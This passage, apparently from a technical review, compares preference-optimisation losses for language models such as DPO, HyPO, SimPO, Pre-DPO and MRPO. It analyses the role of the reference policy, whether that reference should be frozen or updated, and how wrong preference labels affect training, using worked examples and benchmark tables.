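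They object that the reference plays no part when the trained model writes text. Training widens the relative margin, but generation depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, changes one term:

loss = −log σ(β(Δθ − max(0, Δref)))

This loss is the same as DPO when the reference favours the chosen response, and it treats the reference as neutral when the reference favours the rejected one. On the worked pair, the value inside σ falls from 2 to −1 and the factor rises from 0.119 to 0.731.

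HyPO also moves the anchor, by an amount that depends on which response won. If a judge had picked the other response of the worked pair, the reference margin would be 3 and HyPO would keep it. With many judgements of the same two responses, the optimal policy margins are:

| Judges who prefer the response labelled chosen | DPO | No reference | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −1 | 2 | 1.86 |
| 50% | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
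| 12% | −5 | −2 | −4.86 |

HyPO therefore behaves almost as if there were no reference when people disagree with the reference's preference, and almost like DPO when they agree with it. If judges split evenly, DPO keeps the reference's margin between the two responses, while HyPO halves it.

Premature satisfaction is not obviously a fault. For a true reward gap of 2, a policy margin of −1 is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The sign of the margin is also a poor measure of whether the policy is wrong, because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. If tokens average a log-probability of −1, a chosen response three tokens longer than the rejected one gives a reference margin of −3.

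### How much does HyPO gain?

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with plain HyPO, using the same starting model and settings. The policy margin was positive on 55.9% of held-out pairs for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO. HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO (by coincidence the same figure), and the two methods took about the same time to train.

This test used β = 0.01, at which the worked pair's factor would be 0.495 with DPO and 0.502 with HyPO. At this β, clipping has a sizeable effect only when the reference margin is around −100 or lower. Margins of that size probably come mostly from differences in length, so HyPO may mainly strengthen the push on pairs whose chosen response is much longer. The benchmark scores are consistent with this, as plain HyPO raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.9% to 28.5%, but the length-controlled rate only from 24.3%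 to 28.8%.

The main experiments added two things to HyPO. The reference was a model already trained with SimPO, a loss without a reference, and the margin had to exceed a further constant of 10 before multiplication by β. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
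| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On the Llama base model, less than half of the gain comes from clipping, since plain HyPO scores 28.8, below SimPO. Most of the rest comes from the better reference, without which the score falls from 34.7 to 29.3. That reference needed its own training run, and the ablation does not include ordinary DPO with the same reference, which would show how much clipping adds.

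A better reference does not eliminate the negative margins that HyPO clips. Yuan and colleagues calculated Δref on the UltraFeedback training pairs for a raw Llama-3-8B model, its SFT version and the SimPO-trained version. Stronger references favoured the rejected response less often, but even the SimPO-trained model did so on about 45% of pairs. They conclude that improving the reference helps only to a limited extent. Length may explain part of that 45%, because SimPO optimises the average log-probability per token, while Δref was calculated from total log-probabilities.

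### Losses without a reference

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, replaces the comparison with a reference by an average over tokens:

loss = −log σ(β·(ā(chosen) − ā(rejected)) − γ)

Here ā is the policy's average log-probability per token and γ is a target margin. Training needs no second model in memory and no reference log-probabilities, and it improves a quantity closer to the one that matters in generation.

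Averaging log-probability over tokens can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the worked pair's chosen response has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −41, and the rejected one has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40. The policy margin is −1, but the averages are −0.82 and −1.00, so the chosen response already ranks higher under SimPO. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, settings that Pan and colleagues used, the scaled gap of 0.45 is still below the target of 1.2, so the value inside σ is −0.75 and the factor is 0.679.

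Odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage:

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ·log σ(log-odds(chosen) − log-odds(rejected))

In this loss, p is the length-normalised probability of a response and the odds are p/(1 − p). Raheja and Pochhi state that, without a reference policy, the target margin regularises SimPO, while the imitation term and the odds ratio together regularise ORPO.

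SimPO's target margin, γ, can be hard to set. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, point out that γ takes the place of the reference margin in length-normalised DPO, so SimPO in effect assumes the same reference margin for every pair. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs with small reward gaps at β = 2. Its win rate was 49.5% with γ = 1 and 3.2% with γ = 6. Changing γ hardly mattered on pairs with large gaps, but they used β = 10 for those. The value inside σ reaches zero when the gap per token is γ/β. For γ = 6, that is 3 at β = 2 and 0.6 at β = 10, so much of the difference in sensitivity may come from β.

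Their own loss divides the difference between the two averages by the size of their sum, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the example above, it is 0.18/1.82, or about 0.10. Training moves this ratio towards a target taken from the top few per cent of ratios before training, and pairs that already exceed the target have almost no effect.

Fan and colleagues compare these losses on four combinations of model and data. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.0 to 9.9 points above DPO's on all four, but DPO had the higher raw win rate on three. ORPO had lower win rates than DPO on three of the four under both measures. Fan and colleagues' own loss had the best length-controlled win rate on three, and AlphaDPO, which uses a reference policy, had the best on the fourth.

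### What happens as the anchor weakens?

An older study supports keeping the reference. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the SFT model as reference and a range of β values. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and measured how often the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities ranked held-out pairs correctly.

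| β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Implicit reward correct | Policy probabilities correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Lowering β, which weakens the constraint keeping the model close to the reference policy, improved quality up to a point, after which quality fell quickly. A second model, Tulu-2-7B, did best at β = 0.02 and stopped producing usable text at 0.005. At low β, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed by enormous factors. The end-of-text token's probability fell the most, which led to longer answers.

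The last column is directly relevant to premature satisfaction. At β = 0.005 the policy ranked far more pairs correctly than at 0.01, but it wrote worse answers. HyPO's better ranking of held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that it fixes a problem that matters, and its win rates are better evidence for the method.

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference without replacing it, which gives the loss −log σ(βΔθ). They prove that this corresponds to a reinforcement-learning objective with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The bonus keeps the policy varied but does not keep it near any particular model. The best score was 12.84, compared with DPO's 16.25, and answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359. This comparison is little evidence about SimPO, because SimPO adds length normalisation and a target margin.

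The comparison with ORPO shows how much DPO's results depend on tuning. ORPO had scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, while Zephyr, a widely used DPO model with β = 0.1, had scored 13.42. With β = 0.01, DPO outperforms ORPO.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues trained every method in the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, and added a β to ORPO and a similar method. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. After tuning, all the methods did about as well as DPO or worse.

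Whether a method scored responses against a reference or by their odds made little difference. Whether its loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. Pairwise losses compare the chosen response with the rejected one, while pointwise losses separately raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. DPO, SimPO and ORPO are all pairwise, which may be why they perform so similarly. The differences were largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty and mostly vanished on easier or harder ones.

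The policy may still need an anchor. Every policy started from an SFT model and trained briefly at a low learning rate, which limits drift even without a reference in the loss.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that SimPO's gains over DPO may owe more to length normalisation, which DPO can also use, than to the missing reference. SimPO clearly beat DPO when training started from base models with their own SFT stage, by 34.7% to 24.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. DPO was slightly ahead with instruction-tuned models trained on pairs of their own responses, by 52.2% to 51.7% for the corresponding Qwen model. The two responses in a pair differed in length by 47% on average in the first dataset and by 22% in the second, and length normalisation has less to correct when lengths are similar.

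Baseline results vary enough between papers to obscure such differences. Yuan and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 35.1% for DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, while Fan and colleagues report 20.3% for what appears to be the same model and dataset. This gap is larger than any new loss's gain over DPO in either paper.

### A stronger reference

The reference doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference, a later instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. Each score is the best result from several values of β.

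| Reference | Score when training Mistral-7B | Score when training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model improved only with the reference from its own family, although Llama-3-70B was much the stronger reference, scoring 34.40 on the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference has to be compatible with the model being trained, perhaps through similar architecture or training data, but two models are too few to establish that.

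The successful runs used β = 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own reference. A large β keeps the policy's margins close to the reference's, so these runs probably worked partly by copying the stronger model's preferences. The Mistral model ended at 20.25, just below the reference's 20.55.

Pre-DPO first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO to get a stronger reference, then uses that reference to train the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs. With this reference, which Pan and colleagues call a guide, the factors that scale the gradients differ between pairs from the first step instead of all starting at 0.5.

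Suppose the first round moved the worked pair's margin from −3 to −1. In the second round the policy starts again at −3 with a reference margin of −1, so with β = 1 the factor is 0.881. If the first round had instead moved the margin to −5, because other pairs pulled the policy away from this label, the factor would be 0.119. Pre-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first round learned and less to those that conflicted with the rest.

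The guide also raises the target. If a first round of DPO with coefficient β₁ and a second round with β₂ both reached their optimum, the final policy would be proportional to πref·exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂). When the coefficients are equal, as they were for one of the four models, this is the same as halving β. For Qwen2.5-7B they were 0.005 and 0.2, so the second round adds only 2.5% to the exponent and mostly repeats the first round with different weights.

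Pre-DPO improved the length-controlled win rate in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Extra training alone does not explain this, because two epochs of ordinary DPO gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 35.2%, compared with 39.3% for Pre-DPO with the same compute. Pan and colleagues split the data in half to test whether the guide should already have trained on the pairs. On one half, Pre-DPO scored 13.9% with a guide trained on the same pairs and 12.9% with a guide trained on the other half, while DPO scored 11.6%. On the other half, the corresponding scores were 14.1%, 13.8% and 13.9%, which are too close to tell apart. A guide that has already trained on a pair may also have memorised its label, and would then give a wrong label extra weight.

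### Several references at once

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, penalise the policy's KL divergence from several references, each with a weight αₖ. Their method, MRPO, solves an easier lower bound of that objective, and the result is DPO with a single virtual reference:

π̃ref(y|x) = 1 / Σₖ(αₖ/πₖ(y|x))

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest value. If two equally weighted references assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 to a response, the virtual reference assigns it about 0.002. The exact solution, which Aminian and colleagues derived in 2025, is a geometric mean and would give 0.01 before rescaling. With a geometric mean, the combined reference margin is the weighted average of the separate margins. Adding a second reference with equal weight and a margin of 1 would raise the worked pair's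 Δref from −3 to −1 and its factor from 0.119 to 0.5.

References from different families can assign very different probabilities to the same text, so MRPO clips the other references' log-probabilities to a range around those of the initial model. It weights each reference in proportion to |Δₖ|, the absolute value of that reference's margin on the pair. A reference whose margin favours the rejected response therefore gets as much weight as one whose margin favours the chosen response by the same amount. Le and colleagues report that MRPO with two or three references improves on DPO by up to 7% on small preference datasets and by an average of 1.2% on general language benchmarks.

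*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) tested seven references with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It introduced four new ways to set the weights, including one based on each reference's accuracy on validation pairs, and all four beat MRPO's original scheme. But on a safety dataset, ordinary DPO with any one of six of the seven references beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, only the accuracy-weighted sum of separate DPO losses did better, and the error bars are too large to confirm the improvement. The original MRPO failed on UltraFeedback within five batches because its gradients became undefined.

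The seventh reference, Phi-3, was the most overconfident and often wrong, so schemes that reward confidence gave it most of the weight. Among the other six, the choice of reference hardly mattered. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that a reference mainly keeps the text coherent, while the preference pairs supply nearly all of what the policy learns. They compare it to ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero even though no one believes their true values are zero.

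That view conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result that the wrong reference can ruin a model, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui counted how often the policy ranked test pairs correctly. They did not judge the policy's own answers, which can get worse even as ranking improves. They also trained a model of only half a billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, with three to five random seeds and little tuning of β. Their study gives good reason to doubt that several references are worth the trouble, but weaker reason to think that any reference is good enough.

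### A wrong label or a pair worth learning?

When the reference favours the rejected response, HyPO assumes that the label is right and the reference is wrong. If the worked pair's label is a mistake, HyPO pushes the policy in the wrong direction with a factor of 0.731 instead of 0.119. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise in such cases. PerpCorrect, which Qu and colleagues describe, makes the opposite assumption. It detects and corrects wrong labels by comparing the two responses' perplexity, a per-token measure of how unlikely a text is under a model.

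RE-PO and HyPO could train in opposite directions on a pair described by Cao and colleagues. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14. The response labelled as chosen gave the right number, then continued with a long series of unrelated problems, some with wrong answers. RE-PO estimated a probability of only 0.037 that the label was right, so it trained almost entirely on the reversed label. If the rejected response was much shorter, the extra text would make the reference margin strongly negative, and HyPO would push hard towards the rambling answer.

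On UltraFeedback, the sign of the reference margin is very weak evidence of whether a label is wrong. Liu and colleagues' SFT model gave the chosen response the higher probability on only 43.5% of held-out pairs, which is worse than guessing. The Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the dataset's labels in the test described earlier. Even if all of those labels were wrong and all had negative reference margins, they would make up only about 40% of the pairs on which the SFT model favoured the rejected response. On this dataset, it is therefore safer to assume that the label is right even when the margin is negative, though a per-token margin or a stronger reference might be more informative.

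A model trained on other pairs is better at identifying suspect pairs, because its implicit reward cancels out preferences the starting model already had. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained DPO models on half of a dataset and calculated their loss on the other half. Training on pairs with a high loss, which contradict what the model learned from the other half, made the final policy worse. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback and training on the rest from easy to hard raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% over DPO.

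They then tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller, cleaner dataset. Performance still declined when training reached those pairs. They conclude that most hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, and larger models did benefit from more of them. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The reversal test rules out only that most of the hardest pairs were mislabelled. If 30% were, reversing every label would make 70% wrong. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO also includes a tied state for pairs whose label is neither right nor wrong.

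HyPO and Pre-DPO both improve on DPO, although they treat conflict with the reference in opposite ways. These results need not contradict each other, because the two methods use different references. HyPO ignores the reference's preference for a rejected response, even if the model had that preference before it saw any comparisons. Pre-DPO gives less weight to pairs whose label the policy failed to learn from the comparisons. Both treatments can suit the same pair if the starting model favoured the rejected response and training on similar pairs did not change that.

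An uncertainty weight could limit the damage when HyPO is wrong. With a weight of 0.6, HyPO's factor on the worked pair falls from 0.731 to 0.439, still 3.7 times DPO's. The weight would have to be 0.16 to match DPO's factor, far below the values that TUR-DPO typically assigns. It would also have to come from something other than the reference margin, such as a separate reward model, because HyPO discards the reference margin.

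## Should the reference policy stay fixed or be updated?

Most of the losses so far keep the reference policy frozen at the model that training starts from. The policy gradually moves away from that model, and several methods update the reference to follow it. β then limits only how far the policy moves between updates, rather than how far it moves in total. Updating the reference has raised scores on chat benchmarks, but it can also build the effect of wrong labels into the reference used for later training.

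### Four schedules

A frozen reference keeps its starting parameters throughout training. A *soft update* moves it part of the way towards the policy at each step:

new reference parameters = α × policy parameters + (1 − α) × old reference parameters

Repeated soft updates make the reference an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy, with a decay of 1 − α. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Iterative DPO usually replaces the reference between rounds, each a separate training run.

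*ATLAS* (2026) uses EvoDPO, a training method for systems that improve their policy and data over many phases. A fixed reference goes out of date in such systems, so EvoDPO replaces it between phases, but only if the new reference passes a conservative check on prompts from the system's own exploration.

A method can update the reference without updating the model that writes the responses, or vice versa. For example, sDPO, a baseline in *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026), splits a fixed dataset into parts and makes the current policy the reference for the next part. The PPO loop samples new responses throughout but still measures drift from the SFT model.

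| | Fixed dataset | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | DPO | PPO with a penalty towards the SFT model |
| Updated reference | sDPO, TR-DPO, TUR-DPO with an EMA | REBEL, most iterative DPO |

Fresh samples have benefits of their own, so an experiment that changes both things at once can't show which one helped.

### What repeated replacement optimises

Let π₀ be the starting model, and suppose each round of training reaches its optimum for the same reward r. As in REBEL, each round then multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after K rounds the policy is

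π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(K·r(x, y)/β)

Training for K rounds with coefficient β, and updating the reference to the latest policy after each round, has the same optimum as a single round with a frozen reference and a coefficient of β/K. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore penalise distance from the starting model only as much as one round at β = 0.01.

For the worked pair with a true reward gap of 2 and β = 1, each round adds 2 to the policy margin. The fourth column gives the chosen response's share of the combined probability the policy assigns to the two responses.

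| Round | Reference margin | Optimal policy margin | Chosen response's share | Equivalent β, frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 27% | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 73% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.25 |

Training would stop at −1 with a frozen reference, but it never stops if the reference is replaced, because a policy that matches its reference is optimal only if the reward gap is zero.

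In practice, training rounds rarely reach an optimum, and with one label per pair no optimum exists. A reset affects the gradient more immediately. At a policy margin of −1, copying the policy into the reference changes the relative margin from 2 to 0 and the gradient factor from 0.119 to 0.5. If the label is swapped, the factor falls from 0.881 to 0.5. A reset thus stops DPO from concentrating on labels the policy has failed to fit, but it also gives pairs the policy has already learned as much weight as the rest.

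If K rounds at β and one round at β/K have the same optimum, any advantage of updating must come from the path training takes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why that path could matter in reinforcement learning. It measures a model's response coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts. In one constructed problem, the starting model needs at most six samples. A basic policy gradient method then raises the average reward at every step, but for a time it makes the best response exponentially rare. The gradient almost vanishes, and training takes exponentially many steps to recover.

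A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only after coverage has collapsed. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round. Suppose the starting model gives the best response a probability of one sixth, and that response's reward is one point higher than every other response's. Raising its probability to 99% multiplies its odds by 495. This requires a β of about 0.16 or less with a frozen reference, whereas with resets a β of 1 reaches 99% in seven rounds.

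Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, for policies linear in fixed features, several algorithms with resets avoid the collapse, including a version of REBEL that samples from the current policy. It is unclear how much of this applies to DPO on a fixed dataset. A policy gradient weights each response by its current probability, so a response that has become rare contributes almost nothing, whereas DPO trains on every pair in the dataset, however improbable its responses have become.

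### How fast does an EMA reference forget?

Abas and colleagues use a decay of 0.995 to update the reference policy in TUR-DPO. After n steps, the starting parameters' share of the reference is 0.995ⁿ, which is 37% after 200 steps and less than 0.01% after 2,000. They recommend decays between 0.99, which would leave 13% after 200 steps, and 0.997, which would leave 55%.

Their corpus of 614,000 pairs gives about 4,800 steps per epoch at a batch size of 128. In a run over the whole corpus, the SFT model would have almost no weight in the reference for more than half of the epoch. The reference would still be close to the SFT model if the policy had barely moved, because the reference is an average of recent policies.

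To compare an EMA with hard resets, we can assume that averaging the parameters of two similar models roughly averages their log-probabilities. If the policy keeps the worked pair at its optimal relative margin of 2, the reference margin rises by 0.5% of 2, or 0.01, at each step. It therefore rises by 2 every 200 steps, as it would with a hard reset every 200 steps. After n steps, the equivalent coefficient for a frozen reference is β/(1 + αn), so TUR-DPO's default β of 2 would be equivalent to 0.08 by the end of the epoch.

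### TR-DPO on chat benchmarks

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiments on updating the reference with a fixed dataset, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (ICLR 2025). They call their method TR-DPO, after trust-region methods, which keep each optimisation step close to the current solution. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B. The base model went through SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and then learned from UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The instruction-tuned model learned from pairs of its own responses. The table gives win rates.

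| Model and reference | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, frozen (DPO) | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Base, soft, α = 0.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| Base, hard, τ = 32 | 27.7 | 25.7 | 20.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, frozen (DPO) | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, soft, α = 0.8 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, hard, τ = 32 | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |

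The gain on the base model is large. On the instruction-tuned model, the raw win rate rises by about nine points but the length-controlled win rate by only about three, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. The same updates raised IPO's length-controlled score on the base model from 14.4% to 29.5%. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the base model averaged 71.2% with DPO, and 71.1% and 71.3% with the two kinds of update, so the gains seem confined to chat.

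Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of running DPO with their code. Yuan and colleagues report a DPO score of 24.3% for what appears to be the same base model and data, against which the gain would be about three points. However, the baseline Gorbatovski and colleagues borrowed looks about right for their code, because the weakest soft updates, which should behave most like ordinary DPO, scored 17.2% and 16.8%.

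The trend across settings is better evidence than any single comparison. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the base model's score climbed from 17.2% to 27.3%. Shortening τ from 256 to 32 steps raised it from 20.3% to 27.7%. However, an α of 0.9 or a τ below 16 made training and generation unstable.

The results for soft and hard updates are difficult to reconcile, though. The two can be compared by the average age of the policies that make up the reference, which is (1 − α)/α steps for soft updates at every step and (τ − 1)/2 steps for hard updates.

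| Update | Average age in steps | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 0.25 | 27.3 |
| Soft, α = 0.5 | 1 | 21.6 |
| Hard, τ = 16 | 7.5 | 26.4 |
| Soft, α = 0.1 | 9 | 17.2 |
| Hard, τ = 32 | 15.5 | 27.7 |
| Hard, τ = 256 | 127.5 | 20.3 |

A soft update with α = 0.1 should resemble a hard update every 16 or 32 steps, yet it scored about ten points lower, possibly because the code mixed the parameters at intervals instead of at every step. With an interval of 32 steps, the reference policy would lag the trained policy by about 300, 48 and 24 steps for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the scores would be much more consistent with those from hard updates. This would still not explain the instability at α = 0.9.

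If the description is right, the best soft update keeps the policy very close to its reference. The relative margin would stay near zero and the gradient factor near 0.5 on every pair, so the loss would push every margin up at a constant rate. Only the learning rate and the length of training would then limit how far the policy drifts.

### One reset near the end of training

The paper's earlier experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each policy with its DPO counterpart on 500 prompts. Policies trained with hard updates every 512 steps won more often than they lost in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and those trained with soft updates (α = 0.6) did so in three.

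The gains reported in the introduction for these models come from summarising Reddit posts with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With hard updates, TR-DPO won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%. The lead was 14 points for IPO and 15 for KTO, a loss that scores responses individually. But 73,396 training pairs in batches of 128 make only 573 steps, and the only reset of the reference policy came at step 512. The learning rate had decayed so far by then that the remaining 61 steps account for about 1.4% of the learning rate summed over the run.

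These runs differ from the ones without updates only after the reset, and such a small share of training is unlikely to produce leads of 14 or 15 points. The leads are also too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Variation between runs, or a difference in settings that the paper does not list, seems more likely.

### Does updating prevent overoptimisation?

Overoptimisation is a fall in quality as the policy moves away from its starting point, even while the training loss improves. In DPO, the probabilities of both responses often fall as this happens, which moves probability to text outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this is difficult to reverse because the loss flattens as the relative margin grows. With β = 1, the second derivative of the loss is 0.25 at a relative margin of 0 and 0.105 at 2. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy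 returns the margin to 0 and so restores the higher curvature.

A test of the idea used a tiny recurrent network that chooses among nine possible sequences. Supervised training covered three of the sequences, and the preference data consisted of one pair. Over 100 runs, DPO and IPO with a fixed reference policy moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, while the versions that update it moved probability away from those sequences. KTO did not show the problem even with a fixed reference policy.

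The evidence from language models compares DPO and TR-DPO at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The smallest Pythia model was trained on Anthropic's dialogues with each method at a range of β values, and GPT-4 graded its answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low divergence the methods did about equally well. As divergence grew, DPO's grades began to fall earlier, while TR-DPO's peaked higher and stayed above DPO's at the same divergence.

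The paper's best argument that updating the reference does more than weaken the penalty comes from comparing TR-DPO at β = 0.03 with DPO at β = 0.01, which ended up about equally far from the SFT model. The similar distances agree with the β/K rule, because the hard version of TR-DPO reset the reference twice and so had three rounds, although the rounds may not have reached their optima. TR-DPO still had better grades and gave higher probability to both the chosen and the rejected responses, so less probability had moved to other text.

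The reason remains uncertain. The DPO loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so a steeper loss does not by itself stop both probabilities from falling. Updating the reference policy does not eliminate overoptimisation either. At β = 0.01, the model trained with the soft version of TR-DPO began to repeat words.

### TUR-DPO with and without a moving reference

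Abas and colleagues compared an EMA reference with a frozen SFT reference, keeping the rest of TUR-DPO the same.

| Task | Reference | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Frozen | 62.4 | 0.094 |
| GSM8K | EMA, decay 0.995 | 62.8 | 0.087 |
| Factual questions | Frozen | 44.7 | 0.102 |
| Factual questions | EMA, decay 0.995 | 45.1 | 0.096 |

The gain on GSM8K is about five of 1,319 problems, far too few to distinguish from chance. Calibration error is also lower on both tasks, though the table gives no error bars. The moving reference therefore accounts for almost none of TUR-DPO's lead over DPO, which was 4.1 points on GSM8K.

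A difference this small is a little surprising. If the policy had stayed near its optimum as the reference moved, the EMA would have weakened the penalty about 25-fold over an epoch, and changing β that much usually has visible effects. Perhaps the policy stayed well short of its optimum under both references. The EMA also has an average age of 199 steps, older than the reference in TR-DPO's slowest hard schedule on Llama, where the gain was small too.

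Updating the reference also makes the effects of other terms in the loss accumulate. With an added reward gap of γΔr, each completed round increases the policy margin by (Δr* − γΔr)/β, where Δr* is the true reward gap. If γΔr is larger than Δr*, every round moves the policy further towards the rejected response.

### Wrong labels in the next reference

Suppose a wrong label in the first round moves the worked pair's margin from −3 to −5, and the second round has a correct label for the same two responses. If the reference stays frozen, the relative margin is −2, the correct label has a factor of 0.881, and the target policy margin is −1 for a true gap of 2. If the first round's policy becomes the reference, the relative margin is 0, the factor is 0.5, and the target is −3, so the second round only returns the pair to its original margin.

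Fu and Xue make this argument about iterative DPO in general. Their remedy, TPMM-DPO, makes each new reference a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. It learns the weights by fitting preference pairs, with an extra term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy. In the example, an equal mix of the two models would have a margin of about −4, which gives the correct label a factor of 0.731 and a target of −2.

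The experimenters trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Between rounds, they had the policy write new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model label them, then flipped a random share of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each policy's answers to the SFT model's. Both methods use the SFT model as the reference in the first round, so they share that round's results.

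| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Latest policy as reference, round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

Using the latest policy as the reference kept improving the model when the labels were clean, but the third round made it worse when 10% or 30% of labels were flipped. The drop of 1.8 points at 10% is small for about 1,000 test prompts, but two other measures fell further. The win rate on UltraFeedback prompts fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and a length-controlled win rate from 28.7% to 23.4%.

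The β/K rule does not predict this decline. With unlimited data, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels shrinks the reward gap they imply but does not reverse it, so each round would still move the policy in the right direction. The harm must therefore come from the policy fitting individual wrong labels. These errors add up over rounds, but so does what the policy learns from correct labels. More likely, later rounds move the policy far from the SFT model, where the same proportion of errors does more damage, and no term in the loss pulls it back.

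The merged reference also does more than counter label noise. After three rounds, its lead was 6.9 points with clean labels, 8.7 with 10% of labels flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped, so most of the benefit appears without any added noise. Averaging may make a better reference, or the merged model may work because it retains some of the SFT model and so restores part of the original penalty. A run with fresh responses and a frozen SFT reference would help to decide between these explanations, but Fu and Xue do not include one.

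Correcting the loss helped almost as much as changing the reference. rDPO adjusts the loss for a known rate of flipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped, it reached 65.9%, compared with 68.4% for TPMM-DPO and 63.7% for a plain average of the policies. Nobody seems to have combined a corrected loss with a merged reference.

*ADPO* (2025), by contrast, reports that a reference replaced every five epochs beat a fixed one in three of four scenarios with noisy preferences, by 5–11%, in small experiments where the policy kept exploring. The fixed reference did slightly better when the data distribution shifted. Whether to move away from a reference depends on how good it was to begin with, and the fixed one here may have been a poor model to stay near because it had trained for only 30 steps on lightly noisy data.

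### Weights that depend on the relative margin

Methods that detect wrong labels from the policy's own margins rely on a fixed reference. Right after a hard reset, every relative margin is zero because the policy and reference are then identical, so the margins no longer hold any evidence about each label. RE-PO's estimates for the worked pair, 98.5% for a correct label and 54.9% for a swapped one, would both return to the annotator's assumed reliability of 90%.

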